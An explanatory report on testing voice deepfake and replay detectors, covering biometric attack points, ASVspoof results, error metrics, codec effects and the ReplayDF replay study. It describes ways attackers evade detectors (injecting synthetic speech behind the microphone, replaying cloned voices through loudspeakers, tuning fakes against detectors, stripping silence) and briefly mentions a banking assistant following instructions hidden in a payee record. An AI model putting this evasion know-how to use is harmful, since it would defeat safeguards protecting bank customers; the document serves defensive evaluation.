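# Safety evaluations and the channels attackers use: what tests on clean inputs miss

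## How an input reaches a model, and what a clean test leaves out

Developers test AI systems to find out whether they can cause harm and whether their safeguards work. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a system from causing or helping with harm, such as training a chatbot to refuse certain requests or filtering the inputs that reach it. In many of these tests, the tester prepares a set of digital inputs, feeds them straight to the system and counts how often it does the wrong thing.

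In ordinary use, people speak into a phone, point a camera at a document, upload a screenshot that an app has already shrunk, or ask an assistant to read a web page that a stranger wrote. The input channel is the whole route by which an input reaches a model, including capture, transmission, conversion and retrieval. A clean pipeline is a test set-up that leaves the channel out. Testers have decent reasons to use one: clean files are cheap, every laboratory can run the same set, and a change in the score reflects a change in the system rather than a bad phone line. But an attacker may control part of the channel, and then the clean score can be a poor guide to what happens in use.

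Researchers in biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by traits such as voice, face or fingerprint, faced this problem long before chatbots existed, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from their field.

### One spoken request, from mouth to decision

A customer rings her bank and tells its automated assistant to send £400 to her brother. Her words go through roughly these stages, and an attacker could enter through most of them.

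1. Room. Her voice picks up echo and background noise on its way to the handset. An attacker here needs a loudspeaker and a recording or a cloned voice.
2. Microphone. The handset turns air pressure into a voltage and measures it thousands of times a second. An attacker who owns the handset, or has planted software on it, can skip the microphone and supply finished audio instead.
3. Compression. A codec, the algorithm that shrinks audio for sending, throws away detail. Speech researchers commonly work with 16,000 samples a second, enough to hold frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. A traditional phone line carries 8,000 samples a second and so nothing above 4,000 Hz. Any trace of a synthetic voice that sat in the upper half is gone.
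4. Transmission. The network passes the call along, loses bits of it and sometimes compresses it again. Someone with access to the line could alter or replace the signal.
5. Decoding and voice checks. The bank's computers rebuild a waveform. One program compares the voice with the customer's stored voiceprint. Another, the countermeasure, decides whether the input is bona fide (genuine, from the real person, with no attack) or an attack. An intruder in the bank's network could tamper with either program, or swap the voiceprint.
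6. Model. A speech recogniser produces text and a language model works out what the customer wants, perhaps after looking up the brother's payee record. If somebody has hidden instructions in that record, the model may follow them, which is prompt injection.
7. Filter and action. A last rule checks the request (is the sum unusual, is the payee new?) and the software moves the money. An intruder who can overrule this step has no need to fake a voice at all.

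A clean test of the countermeasure typically begins at the voice checks, with a good recording read from disk. Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ASVspoof 2019*, report on one round of a public contest for voice countermeasures. The speech in its database derives from recordings of people reading sentences aloud in a hemi-anechoic chamber, a room built to absorb echo. Testers can simulate some of the missing stages in software. *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (2025) adds background noise, simulated room echo, coarser digital rounding and a codec running at rates from 1 to 31 kilobits per second. These additions imitate what the channel does to a signal, but not what a person who has taken control of the channel could do.

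### The biometric map of attack points

Researchers at IBM drew a route like this for biometric logins in 2001. Ratha, Connell and Bolle (2001), in *An Analysis of Minutiae Matching Strength*, outlined the security holes in such a login, with unattended uses such as online shopping particularly in mind. Roberts (2006), in *Biometric Attack Vectors and Defences*, redrew the team's map with eight points of attack:

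- a fake shown to the sensor
- a signal replayed behind the sensor
- the feature extractor, which boils a sample down to a set of measurements
- those measurements on their way to the matcher
- the matcher itself
- the stored reference templates
- the templates on their way to the matcher
- the final decision

Sources differ on the number of attack points. *Direct attacks using fake images in iris verification* (2021) also credits the IBM group with eight. Biometric Update's *CLR Labs compares biometric spoof evaluations, urges attention to injection attacks* repeats a testing laboratory's figure of nine. The IBM group's longer report, by Bolle, Connell and colleagues (2002), in *Biometrics 101*, lists eleven because it adds enrolment, another channel around the database, and the application that the login protects. A later framework reached twenty, and Roberts complained that the maps were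 getting too complicated for practitioners to use.

Most of the debate since then is about the sensor and the channel directly after it. Bolle and colleagues already thought the greatest threat was fake or previously captured biometrics, presented physically or electronically.

Voice researchers turned those two entrances into two test scenarios. In physical access, the attacker plays something to the system's own microphone, in a room with echoes. In logical access, the attacker sends a signal into the system behind the sensor. Nautsch and colleagues give the example of telephone banking, where attackers connect and send synthetic or converted speech, bypassing the microphone. The international standard for biometrics calls a physical access attack a presentation attack, meaning a fake shown or played to the sensor. In face recognition, the closest counterpart to logical access is the injection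 attack, in which fake data is inserted into the stream after the camera. In the IBM report, "replay" includes old data resubmitted behind the sensor, but in the ASVspoof contests it means a recording played to the microphone.

A "logical" attack is no tamer than a "physical" one, because an attacker who bypasses the sensor keeps much more control over the signal that reaches the model. In a physical attack, the loudspeaker alters the sound, the room adds reverberation and the microphone adds noise, and the attacker only partly controls these effects. Logical attacks can also involve noise. The ASVspoof contests of 2015 and 2019 used clean speech for their logical access tasks, which may be why the term suggests a noise-free signal, but for the next edition the organisers sent both genuine and fake speech over internet calls and the public telephone network (*ASVspoof 2021*, 2022).

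Hadid, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Biometrics systems under spoofing attack*, point out that a layman can hold up a photograph or a fake finger, while attacks inside the digital part of the system take specialist skill or equipment. Encryption can also block attacks inside the system, but not a mask. This argument seems right for a fingerprint reader bolted to a door. It fits phone banking less well, because the "sensor" is whatever handset the caller uses, and an attacker can bypass it without breaking into anything at the bank.

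Which route into the model matters therefore depends on the attacker. A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they want, what they can reach and what they can observe. *VoxAnchor* (2026), which describes a system that checks speech against radar readings of the speaker's throat, has an unusually explicit threat model. The attacker knows how the system works but has no access to the model's private weights. They can make convincing fake speech and play it through loudspeakers, but they can't reproduce the movements of a living throat. Their two routes are digital injection and physical replay. The threat model excludes an attacker who replaces both the audio and the radar stream with another matched pair. Readers may find that exclusion too generous to the defence, but they can challenge it because it is stated.

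### Distortion, entry point and adaptation

A clean test can omit three separate things, and a tester who restores one of them can easily believe the job is done.

A channel can distort an input without any attacker. Detectors trained on clean audio lose accuracy when phone networks, streaming platforms or messaging apps compress the signal, according to *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026). The study tested whether 36 measurable properties of speech still separate real from fake across seven codec and channel conditions. Thirty-three passed a test of statistical significance, but only four showed a large effect, and all four describe the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract. Compression can also make genuine speech look fake. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026), three different detectors consistently gave heavily compressed genuine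 recordings high scores for being fake because they treated the compression itself as evidence of forgery.

The route an attack takes into a system changes what the defence can detect. When an attacker injects audio digitally, the radar system from the earlier example picks up an empty room. A loudspeaker puts a real source of sound in front of the sensor, so the system has to tell a vibrating machine from a throat. These are different detection problems, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the other. Adding noise to the test files doesn't help, because the files still enter the system by the same route.

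An adaptive attacker designs the attack with the defence and the channel in mind. Hadid and colleagues explain that biometric evaluations traditionally used only "zero-effort" impostors, who claim to be someone else but make no attempt at imitation. In their illustration, a system that wrongly accepts under 10% of such impostors accepts over 60% of deliberate fakes at the same setting.

A newer attack can do similar damage to a deepfake detector. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) tested a detector with an error rate of 2.85% on a standard benchmark, using the threshold that gives that rate. The detector flagged 55.90% of the output of an ordinary speech synthesiser, YourTTS, but only 12.55% of the samples from the study's own impersonation attack, not far above the 8.05% of genuine recordings it flagged. The phone line played no part in this, since only the attack changed while the detector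 and threshold stayed the same. An attacker who tuned fakes against the detector itself would presumably do at least as well.

### Scores, thresholds and a worked example

A detector of this kind gives each input a score, and the operator chooses a threshold. If a higher score means "more likely genuine", the system accepts inputs that score above the threshold and rejects the rest. Raising the threshold keeps out more fakes but also turns away more real customers. *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* (2021) treats the rates of these two errors, accepting fakes and rejecting real customers, as rough measures of security and convenience.

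Researchers usually summarize a detector's performance with one number, the equal error rate (EER). FAR(τ) is the share of attacks that the detector accepts at threshold τ, and FRR(τ) is the share of genuine inputs it rejects. The EER is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal, and a lower EER is better. With a finite set of recordings, the rates may never match exactly, so researchers use the τ that makes the gap between them smallest. Testers can find that τ because they know which recordings are fake, but a bank answering live calls doesn't have that information.

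In a hypothetical example, a detector scores 1,000 genuine recordings and 1,000 fakes, all clean files. The genuine scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 70, and the fake scores follow one with a mean of 30. Both have a standard deviation of 10. The bank fixes its threshold at 50, two standard deviations from each mean, so the detector misclassifies about 2.3% of each group, and the EER is about 2.3%. Now suppose the same recordings arrive by telephone, and the codec strips out cues that the detector had treated as signs of forgery, so every score rises by 15 points.

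| Condition | Genuine callers rejected, of 1,000 | Fakes accepted, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean files, threshold 50 | 23 | 23 |
| Telephone, threshold still 50 | fewer than 1 | 309 |
| Telephone, threshold moved to 65 | 23 | 23 |

With the threshold unchanged, the bank lets in 31% of the fakes. Its customers notice nothing because the detector almost never turns them away. A tester who computed a fresh EER on the telephone recordings would get 2.3% again, because the scores have shifted without changing order. Zhou and Wang (2026) prove in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* that no strictly increasing transformation of the scores can change the EER. So running the test through a real phone line isn't enough if the tester reports only an EER.

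The attack success rate is closer to what the bank cares about. It is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal under stated conditions, so it depends on both the goal and the conditions. If the goal is to get one call past the detector, the rate in the example is 31%. If the goal is to move money, the rate is lower, because the fake must also match the voiceprint and get past the final filter. If an attacker can call five times and needs to get past the detector only once, the rate rises to 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. This assumes that the calls succeed or fail independently, which is probably not quite true.

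Real shifts can also have the opposite effect. Zhou and Wang froze the threshold of a leading detector, which had an EER of 0.21% on its home benchmark, and applied it to In-the-Wild, a separate collection of 31,779 genuine and fake clips. The detector accepted only 0.3% of the fakes but rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech. Its EER on the new collection was 11.2%, which looks mediocre rather than disastrous. The two collections differ in more than the channel, so the errors can't all be attributed to compression. Still, a bank couldn't run a service that turned away nearly four out of five real customers, so it would lower the threshold and accept more fakes.

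Moving the threshold can correct a shift in scores, but not a greater overlap between genuine and fake scores. In *When Normality Shifts*, Niekurzak, Kozuch and colleagues (2026) built a detector from genuine speech alone. Its equal error rate rose from 8.45% on the clean benchmark to 22.12% on a later one with new synthesis systems and lossy compression, where no threshold would separate genuine from fake speech well.

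Even for a simple shift, someone has to find the new threshold. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) recommends setting thresholds separately for each domain and rechecking them regularly, and advises against using detectors as the main gate for financial transactions. Automatic rechecking is risky on live traffic, where nobody has marked the fakes. The most effective of the seven corrections that Zhou and Wang tried on In-the-Wild cut the average of the two error rates from 39.5% to 24.4%. On another benchmark, the same correction made the detector accept every fake, because the correction assumed a roughly even mix of real and fake speech and 96% of that benchmark was fake.

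## Voice spoofing challenges: separate tests for the telephone line and the microphone

Much of the evidence on voice detectors comes from ASVspoof, a public series of contests on detecting fake speech. ASV stands for automatic speaker verification, which checks that a caller's voice matches a stored voiceprint. The organisers have changed the test in every round, often because the previous round had left something out, so the series is also a record of what clean voice tests miss.

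Before the ASVspoof series began in 2013, researchers mostly tested detectors on in-house recordings with a few kinds of attack, and without shared data they had trouble comparing results, according to *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019). In an ASVspoof round, every team trains on the same labelled recordings, then returns one score for each recording in a second, unlabelled set. The organisers, who know which recordings are fake, use the scores to calculate error rates.

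The 2015 round covered synthetic speech and voice conversion, in which software makes one person's speech sound like someone else's. The 2017 round covered replayed recordings. The 2019 round covered all of these, with synthetic and converted speech in a logical access track and replayed recordings in a physical access track.

### Who owns the microphone

*ASV spoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes logical access from physical access by who chooses the microphone. Telephone banking is logical access because customers call from their own phones. A voice lock on a warehouse door is physical access because the lock's designer chose and installed the microphone. In each track, the organisers assumed something close to the worst case for the defender. The logical access attacks use fake speech that no room or loudspeaker has altered, and the physical access attacks use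 a recording of the real user made secretly in the same room.

For logical access, the organisers generated fakes with 17 systems that used speech synthesis, voice conversion or both. Teams trained on 2,580 genuine recordings and 22,800 fakes from six of those systems. The final test had 63,882 fakes from two of the six and from the 11 systems not used in training, so a detector that had learned only the characteristics of the six training systems would have done poorly.

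The organisers simulated the physical access attacks without playing any audio to a microphone. They combined three room sizes (none above 20 square metres), three levels of reverberation and three distances between talker and microphone to create 27 acoustic settings. In each setting they simulated nine attacks, varying the attacker's distance from the victim and the quality of the loudspeaker. The best grade of loudspeaker, "perfect", added no distortion. Simulation let them change one factor at a time and produce tens of thousands of replays with little effort. The simulated rooms contained no background noise.

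The rules forbade teams to use logical access data in the physical access track, or the reverse. They also forbade outside speech recordings, though teams could add other sounds, such as measured room echoes, to the official data. A team could enter a different detector in each track. Keeping the data separate makes each score easier to interpret, since a good result on the telephone track can't be due to loudspeaker data. But the contest couldn't show whether a single detector can protect both the telephone line and the microphone, and defenders won't know in advance which one a real attacker will use.

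### Scoring the detector and the voice check together

The early rounds ranked detectors on their own, by equal error rate. But a detector normally works alongside a speaker verification system, and an attacker has to get past both. A fake that gets past the detector does no harm if the verification system rejects it for not sounding like the customer. A detector that catches only fakes the verification system would reject anyway adds little security, and it can still reject genuine customers.

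In 2019 the organisers therefore moved to the tandem detection cost function (t-DCF), which puts a price on the mistakes of the two systems combined. With FRR(τ) and FAR(τ) again standing for the detector's two error rates, the normalised cost is:

t-DCF(τ) = [C₀ + C₁ · FRR(τ) + C₂ · FAR(τ)] / [C₀ + min(C₁, C₂)]

C₀ is the cost of the verification system's own mistakes, which would remain even with a perfect detector. C₁ is the extra cost if the detector rejects everyone. C₂ is the extra cost if it accepts every fake, and it depends on how many of those fakes the verification system would accept. The denominator is the cost of a detector that accepts everything or of one that rejects everything, whichever is lower, so a score of 1 means that the detector doesn't help. The organisers report the lowest score over all thresholds.

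The evaluation plan for *ASVspoof 2021* sets priors equivalent to 10,000 login attempts of which 9,405 are by the rightful user, 95 by ordinary impostors and 500 with fake speech. The penalty is 1 for wrongly rejecting the user and 10 for wrongly accepting anyone else. These priors and penalties are unchanged from 2019.

Suppose a verification system makes 5% errors on both users and ordinary impostors, and accepts 60% of fakes. The errors on users and impostors cost about 518, and the accepted fakes cost another 3,000. A detector with 2% errors of each kind reduces the total from 3,518 to about 755, for a t-DCF of 0.21. Now suppose the fakes are poor imitations and the verification system accepts only 10% of them. The same detector reduces the total from 1,018 to about 705, for a t-DCF of 0.69. Even a perfect detector would score 0.51 here, because the verification system would still make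 errors on users and ordinary impostors. The organisers call this lower limit the ASV floor.

The t-DCF scores need to be compared with the floor. The best logical access entry in 2019, a combination of seven detectors, had an EER of 0.22% and a t-DCF of 0.069, close to the floor of 0.063. Nautsch and colleagues point out that its t-DCF against A17, the worst attack, was over six times higher, at 0.44. The floor for A17 was also much higher, at 0.42, so the verification system must already have been rejecting most of those fakes, leaving little for the detector to catch. The best single detector scored 0.99 against A17, so it was useless against that attack despite a respectable overall EER of 5.06%.

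In the physical access tests, speaker verification and spoofing detection combined performed worse in rooms with more reverberation, although the detectors themselves did better there. A replayed voice passes through the room twice, so the extra echo makes it easier to detect, but the echo hurt speaker verification more than it helped detection. Anyone judging a voice lock by the detector's EER alone would have wrongly concluded that it works better in such rooms.

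The t-DCF has weaknesses too. The organisers assume that 5% of attempts are attacks, but the rate in a real service may differ. They also use the labels to pick the best threshold, so the t-DCF, like the EER, can miss the effect of a channel that shifts all the scores. It doesn't measure how much time, skill or equipment an attack takes, which formal security assessments try to grade.

### The hidden test on real replays

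The 2019 organisers hid a small set of real replays in the physical access data and excluded it from the ranking. They recorded 26 people in a meeting room and two offices, producing 540 genuine recordings and 2,160 replays through loudspeakers. The table compares the five best single systems with the organisers' two baselines.

| System | EER on simulated replays (%) | EER on real replays (%) |
|---|---|---|
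| T28 | 0.52 | 19.68 |
| T10 | 1.08 | 37.04 |
| T45 | 1.23 | 25.03 |
| T44 | 1.29 | 41.11 |
| T53 | 1.66 | 32.64 |
| Baseline B01 | 11.04 | 12.73 |
| Baseline B02 | 13.54 | 29.44 |

T28, the best single system on simulated replays, misclassified about one in five real recordings. T44 did only somewhat better than chance. B01, the free baseline, had trailed all five by a wide margin but now beat them all, so a buyer who had chosen a detector from the public ranking would have done better with B01.

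Simple methods could fail, as neural networks did. B02 uses the same kind of statistical model as B01, with a different set of sound measurements, and its error rate more than doubled. Combining detectors did not reliably solve the problem either. T45, T44 and T10 all did better on real replays with a combination than with their single systems, but the best of the three still had an EER of 20.02%. T28's three-part entry was slightly better than its single system on simulated replays (0.39%) and much worse on real ones (30.74%).

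Nautsch and colleagues think additive noise is the likely cause, because the simulated rooms lacked the background noise of real ones. They found that results on real and simulated replays agreed better when the real room was quiet. They also suggest that the detectors may have over-fitted to the simulation, learning its peculiarities rather than anything general about replay. The two explanations overlap, since a silent background is one of those peculiarities.

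The real attacks should, if anything, have been easier to detect, because none of them used a loudspeaker of the "perfect" grade, which the simulated set included. Sampling error can't explain the gap either, because T28's error rose by 19 percentage points and each point is about five genuine recordings. The hidden set is small, with three rooms and 26 speakers, so the ranking of the systems is less certain than the size of the increase in error.

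Error rates for replay detection fell sharply between the 2017 and 2019 rounds, but the organisers think this was probably due to differences in the data. For example, the 2017 recordings contained background noise, which the 2019 simulations lacked.

### Real telephone lines in 2021

For the next round, the organisers sent the logical access recordings over real lines. Six of the seven conditions involved transmission, and the seventh left the audio unchanged. Some calls stayed within a local network, while others ran from France to Italy or Singapore. One condition used calls from a mobile phone in Spain over the public telephone network, where the organisers could neither control nor identify every codec. Teams got no new training data and had to build their detectors from the clean 2019 recordings, although they could run those through compression software.

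The organisers reused the attack systems from the 2019 test and spread speakers and attacks evenly over the seven conditions, so a difference in results between two conditions is good evidence about the effect of the line.

Overall, the telephone line reduced detection accuracy only to a limited extent. The winning team reached an EER of 1.32%, and the costs of the best entries were close to the lowest possible value. Calls that kept the higher frequencies were easier to classify than narrowband ones. Call distance made almost no difference, so the organisers suggest that future rounds could use a local network.

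One combination of attack and phone line was worse than the average. Attack A18, a voice conversion system, was hard to detect even in clean audio, where the ten best entries had a median t-DCF of roughly 0.4. The median rose above 0.8 over the public telephone network and to about 0.7 with GSM, the old mobile phone codec. Part of that rise may come from the verification system, which the t-DCF also reflects, but the organisers interpreted it as a detection problem. Because an attacker can choose both the voice software and the line, the worst result matters more than the average.

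The mild overall result also comes from detectors whose builders knew they would be tested on telephone audio. The top five teams all altered their training recordings to prepare, and the winner used transmission codecs. Detectors without that preparation do far worse. *Clustering-Free End-to-End Spoof Diarization with Encoder-Decoder Attractors* (2026) describes a new detector whose training data had no codec or channel effects. On the 2021 telephone data, its EER was 3.97% without a codec, 32.45% over the public telephone network and 41.85% with GSM. Results varied considerably between training runs (the standard deviation for GSM was about 10 points), but not enough to plausibly explain the difference.

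A second result from 2026 is harder to interpret. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, the neural detector AASIST, trained on clean 2019 recordings, had an EER of 1.73% on the 2019 test and 30.7% on the 2021 test. On 2021 recordings sent over the public telephone network, the EER was 46.7%, close to guessing, but it was already 23.7% on those that had passed through no codec. The paper attributes the rise from 1.73% to 23.7% to unfamiliar attacks, which can't be right because the 2019 test used the same attack systems. Something else about the recordings or the set-up must have changed, so only the further rise, from 23.7% to 46.7%, is reasonable evidence about the telephone network.

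Training with codecs does seem to work when the codecs are known in advance. The same study tested a simple detector built on 36 measurements of speech, and its error rate varied by 13 points across the seven conditions. After training with codecs, the range shrank to about 2 points. However, three of the training codecs also appeared in the test, so the result is weak evidence of how the detector would handle an unforeseen codec.

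### Real rooms in 2021

The 2021 physical access track switched to nine real rooms. With three microphones and six talker positions, these gave 162 settings, and the final test contained 627,264 replays. Teams again had to train on the simulated replays from 2019, so the track repeated the hidden test on a much larger scale.

In the microphone test, no entry came close to the best possible score. Almost half of the entries beat the best baseline, but none did nearly as well as the leading teams had on telephone speech. Attackers did better when they used good microphones and loudspeakers, and when they had recorded the victim from nearby. The organisers attribute the poor results to the mismatch between simulated training data and real test data.

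The organisers also hid a set of simulated replays in the evaluation, made using echoes and background noise measured in the same real rooms. The ten best systems did even worse on these, and four of them scored above 0.99, the level of a useless detector. This was surprising because the systems had trained on simulated replays. The organisers suspect that the new simulation lost traces of real recording and playback that the detectors relied on. Teams could also check their entries against a sample of real replays during the contest, which may have led them to rely on those traces. Adding measured noise and echo did not make the simulation a safe substitute for replays recorded in a real room.

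Even in the real-room test, the "genuine" talker was a high-quality loudspeaker playing studio recordings, because the organisers needed the same sentences in every position. The detectors therefore had to distinguish speech that had passed through a loudspeaker once from speech that had done so twice. A voice-operated door lock has an easier, or at least different, task, because its real users speak to it directly. *ASVspoof 2021* lists human talkers among the improvements still to make.

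### Compressed deepfakes, and what the detectors learned from silence

The third track in 2021 dealt with fake speech posted online. The attacker wants to fool listeners rather than a speaker verification system, so the organisers went back to the EER as the metric. They compressed recordings with common media formats (MP3, M4A and Ogg), sometimes two in a row, as happens when someone downloads a clip from one site and uploads it to another. The fakes came from more than 100 attack systems.

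During the contest, teams could check their systems by submitting scores for a small "progress" set. Of 33 systems, 23 had an EER below 10% on this set, and the best was below 1%. In the final test, every system had an EER above 15%.

The main reason was a change in where the recordings came from, rather than compression. The progress set used the familiar source material from 2019, while the final test added speech from two voice conversion contests, held in 2018 and 2020. When the organisers split the results by source, they traced the problem to the new genuine speech. The detectors scored the new fakes much like the old ones, but gave the new genuine recordings consistently lower scores than the familiar genuine ones. Compression had a smaller effect. Error rates differed somewhat between formats, and double compression did little extra harm.

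Silence is part of the explanation. Each track also included a hidden set of recordings from which software had removed the stretches without speech. The ten best systems did substantially worse on these recordings, both for telephone speech and for compressed deepfakes, and especially against text-to-speech fakes. The genuine 2019 recordings have long silences at the start or end. Voice conversion preserves these silences because it starts from a real recording, but text-to-speech software doesn't produce them. A detector could therefore score well by using the amount of silence in a file.

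To test how well this cue works alone, the organisers built a "detector" that measured only the proportion of silence. The table compares it with the winning entry, T23. The T23 figures cover all compression formats, while the silence figures cover only uncompressed recordings, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

| Genuine speech from | Fakes from | T23, EER (%) | Silence alone, EER (%) |
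|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 source | 2019 source | 0.33 | 24.98 |
| 2019 source | 2018 and 2020 contests | 0.60 | 9.19 |
| 2018 contest | all sources | 23.39 | 44.17 |
| 2020 contest | all sources | 16.98 | 51.14 |
| all sources | all sources | 15.63 | 37.59 |

A program that ignored what the speech sounded like could separate the 2019 genuine recordings from the newer fakes with about 9% error, but it was nearly useless when the genuine speech came from elsewhere. T23 was far more accurate but also did worse in those cases. This doesn't prove that T23 used silence, and a detector with a 0.33% error rate must have learned much more than that. Still, the organisers would not be surprised if the entries had partly learned to associate genuine speech with a certain amount of silence.

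Removing silence also hurt replay detection. The length of the pauses can't explain this, because playing back a recording doesn't change its duration. The background sound in a pause may be legitimate evidence of a second room or device, but it is fragile because an attacker can remove the pauses too.

After the contest, researchers reduced the failures on new genuine speech by using models pretrained on large outside speech collections, which the rules had forbidden, and by adding altered copies of the training data. The best published EER on the deepfake track fell from about 15.6% to 2.85%. The ban on outside data had made the teams comparable, but it had also limited them to one narrow sample of genuine speech.

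### ASVspoof 5: more codecs, no microphone

The fifth round, in 2024, addressed several of these complaints. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a new database of speech from 1,922 people, recorded on many kinds of devices instead of in a studio. The organisers cut the silence from the start and end of every test recording. They used uncompressed audio and 11 codec conditions, and one of the codecs was Encodec, which compresses sound with a neural network.

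The organisers also let the attackers adapt to a limited extent. One group of contributors built speech synthesisers, and the organisers trained stand-in detectors on the output. A second group tuned its own attacks against those stand-ins before submitting them. Seven of the 16 attacks in the final test also used adversarial filters, which alter fake speech to mislead the detector, the verification system or both. The attackers could not query the contestants' own detectors, so they were weaker than an attacker who can probe the deployed system.

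The fifth round dropped the physical access track, which tested attacks through the microphone. One of its two new tracks covers detection alone, with social media in mind. The other covers speaker verification that must also withstand fakes, with telephony in mind, and its attacker injects speech directly into the line, so the sound never passes through air. The fifth round therefore doesn't follow up the replay results of 2019 and 2021. No round so far has tested synthetic speech played to a microphone, although the 2021 organisers saw no reason why an attacker couldn't do it. Few researchers used the 2021 replay data after that contest either, so the microphone now gets the least attention even though its test results were the worst.

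The two baseline detectors, both strong on earlier rounds, had EERs of 29% and 36% on the new data. The best team using only the official training data reached 8.61%, and the best team using outside data reached 2.59%.

The organisers also checked how detectors would do at a threshold fixed in advance. They computed it from assumed costs and an assumed 5% rate of attack, treating each score as a measure of how strongly the evidence favours genuine speech. At that threshold, three of the five best entries with outside data, including the winner, accepted every fake, because the teams had scaled their scores from 0 to 1 and that whole range fell on the "genuine" side. This isn't evidence of poor detection, since rescaling can fix it and the rules only encouraged teams to supply scores on the right scale. But it does show that a bank can learn little from the ranking about how a detector will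 perform if used as delivered.

Results have kept improving. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues, 2026) reports an EER of 3.60% for the detector in its combined system, which builds on a model pretrained on 4.5 million hours of speech. On the development data, which used different attacks, the detector's EER was 0.24%.

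Commercial detectors do better. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a company's paper on its own product, reports at least 99.69% accuracy in each of the 12 transmission conditions, which include real telephone and Bluetooth devices. It also lists leaderboard EERs between 0.38% and 0.79% for four competitors. On these recordings, compression and telephone transmission are no longer much of a problem for the best systems.

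It is less clear whether that holds for other recordings. In *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026), the EERs of two detectors rose from 8% to 9% on ASVspoof 5 to between 31% and 45% on new test sets built around neural codecs. When trained on the new material instead, both detectors had an error of about 10% on one of those sets but did worse than chance on ASVspoof 5. The commercial systems start from a much lower error rate and may be less affected.

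Neural codecs also make the channel and the attack harder to tell apart, because a speech synthesiser can use a codec to generate a fake voice and a phone service can use the same codec to compress a real call. The study found that its detectors had learned the traces of particular codecs, so as they got better at catching codec-based fakes, they became more likely to reject genuine callers whose networks used the same codecs.

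## Replayed deepfakes: an attack that falls between two tracks

The two tracks of ASVspoof 2019 differed in both the content of the attack and its route to the system. Content and route can combine in four ways, and the contest covered two.

| Content of the audio | Sent as data | Played to a microphone |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of the real person | No track | Physical access track |
| Synthetic or converted speech | Logical access track | No track |

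*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) lists the split between tracks as a strength of the 2019 round because it clarified the two problems. But a team could have won both tracks without knowing how its detectors handle a cloned voice played through a loudspeaker, an attack that needs only cloning software and a playback device.

The top left cell is empty for a better reason. If an attacker sends a stolen recording straight into a call, the audio is genuine speech that has not been played through a loudspeaker, so a detector that examines only the sound has no signs of synthesis or replay to find. A bank would have to catch this attack another way, such as by asking the caller to repeat a new phrase.

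Playing a cloned voice through a loudspeaker can make it harder to detect, even though the sound should carry traces of both synthesis and playback. Playback can weaken the traces of synthesis, and a detector trained on clean files of synthetic speech has not learned to flag loudspeaker sound.

An early sign of the problem came from a simulation in *Room Impulse Responses help attackers to evade Deep Fake Detection* (Luong, Truong and colleagues, 2024), which added echo to uncompressed fakes from the 2021 deepfake track and left the genuine speech unchanged. A room impulse response is a measurement of how a room and its equipment respond to a very short sound. Software can use it to make any echo-free recording sound as if it had been recorded in that room. With the added echo, the EER of one leading detector rose from 2.34% to 4.00%, and that of another from 2.78% to 5.90%.

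### ReplayDF: 109 loudspeaker and microphone pairs

In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) played audio deepfakes through loudspeakers and re-recorded them with microphones. Their dataset, ReplayDF, covers 109 loudspeaker-microphone combinations, six European languages and four speech generators (Bark, VITS and two versions of XTTS). For each combination, they recorded ten fakes per language and generator, plus an equal number of genuine clips, for a total of 52,320 recordings (132.5 hours).

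The team also kept the original file for every replayed recording. Replayed genuine speech still counts as genuine in ReplayDF, so the test measures whether a detector can tell human speech from synthetic speech after playback, not whether it can detect the playback itself.

All six published detectors that the team tried did worse on the replays. The EER of the best one, W2V2-AASIST, rose from 10.6% on the original files to 24.8% on the replays, and another detector's rose from 13.3% to 37.3%. The team then retrained W2V2-AASIST on five different datasets, three times each. The best dataset gave an EER of 4.7% on the original files and 18.2% on the replays, while ASVspoof 5 gave 12.5% and 34.8%.

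The next table shows the share of clips that the best version classified correctly at a fixed threshold, separating the two kinds of mistake. The last column is for a version that the team retrained with room responses.

| Clips | Original files (%) | Replays (%) | Replays, after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine speech | 98.3 | 97.7 | 98.6 |
| Bark | 82.6 | 40.7 | 56.9 |
| VITS | 82.2 | 53.4 | 65.8 |
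| XTTS v1.1 | 100.0 | 66.3 | 76.2 |
| XTTS v2 | 100.0 | 59.4 | 73.6 |

Playback barely affected the genuine speech, but it reduced the share of fakes the detector caught from 91% to 55%, averaged over the four generators. An operator who kept the same threshold would accept 45% of the replayed fakes, much more than an EER of 18.2% suggests.

Some detectors fail in the opposite direction. Müller and colleagues warn that detectors trained on older datasets, such as the 2019 ASVspoof data, can learn to treat poor sound quality as a sign of fakery, because noise patterns in those datasets differ between real and fake speech. Such a detector labels nearly everything in ReplayDF as fake. It would stop the attack but also reject genuine customers with poor microphones.

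### What playback does to the evidence

Noise alone doesn't seem to explain the result, although replays are noisier than files. Müller and colleagues added three kinds of artificial noise to the original files, at levels between 15 and 40 decibels below the speech. Accuracy on the four generators changed by between −2.3 and +3.1 percentage points, and accuracy on genuine speech didn't change. Playback had lowered accuracy by between 29 and 42 points.

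Playing speech through a loudspeaker and re-recording it in a room adds noise, but it also weakens some frequencies, strengthens others and smears each sound over the moments that follow. Müller and colleagues conclude that this removes artefacts of synthesis that the detectors depend on. Another possibility is that playback adds something the detectors associate with real speech, since people make real recordings in rooms and a speech generator's output may have no room acoustics. The noise test makes added noise an unlikely main cause, at least at the levels tested, but it rules out neither explanation, and both may be true.

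Separate evidence suggests that detectors can rely on by-products of processing. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, tested their company's commercial detector on real sentences in which an editing program had replaced one word with synthetic speech. The detector caught 31.0% of the edits from one program and 36.6% from another. It caught all of them when the whole file had also passed through the editing program's neural codec. The synthetic word was the same in both cases, so the detector must have responded to traces the codec left in the rest of the file.

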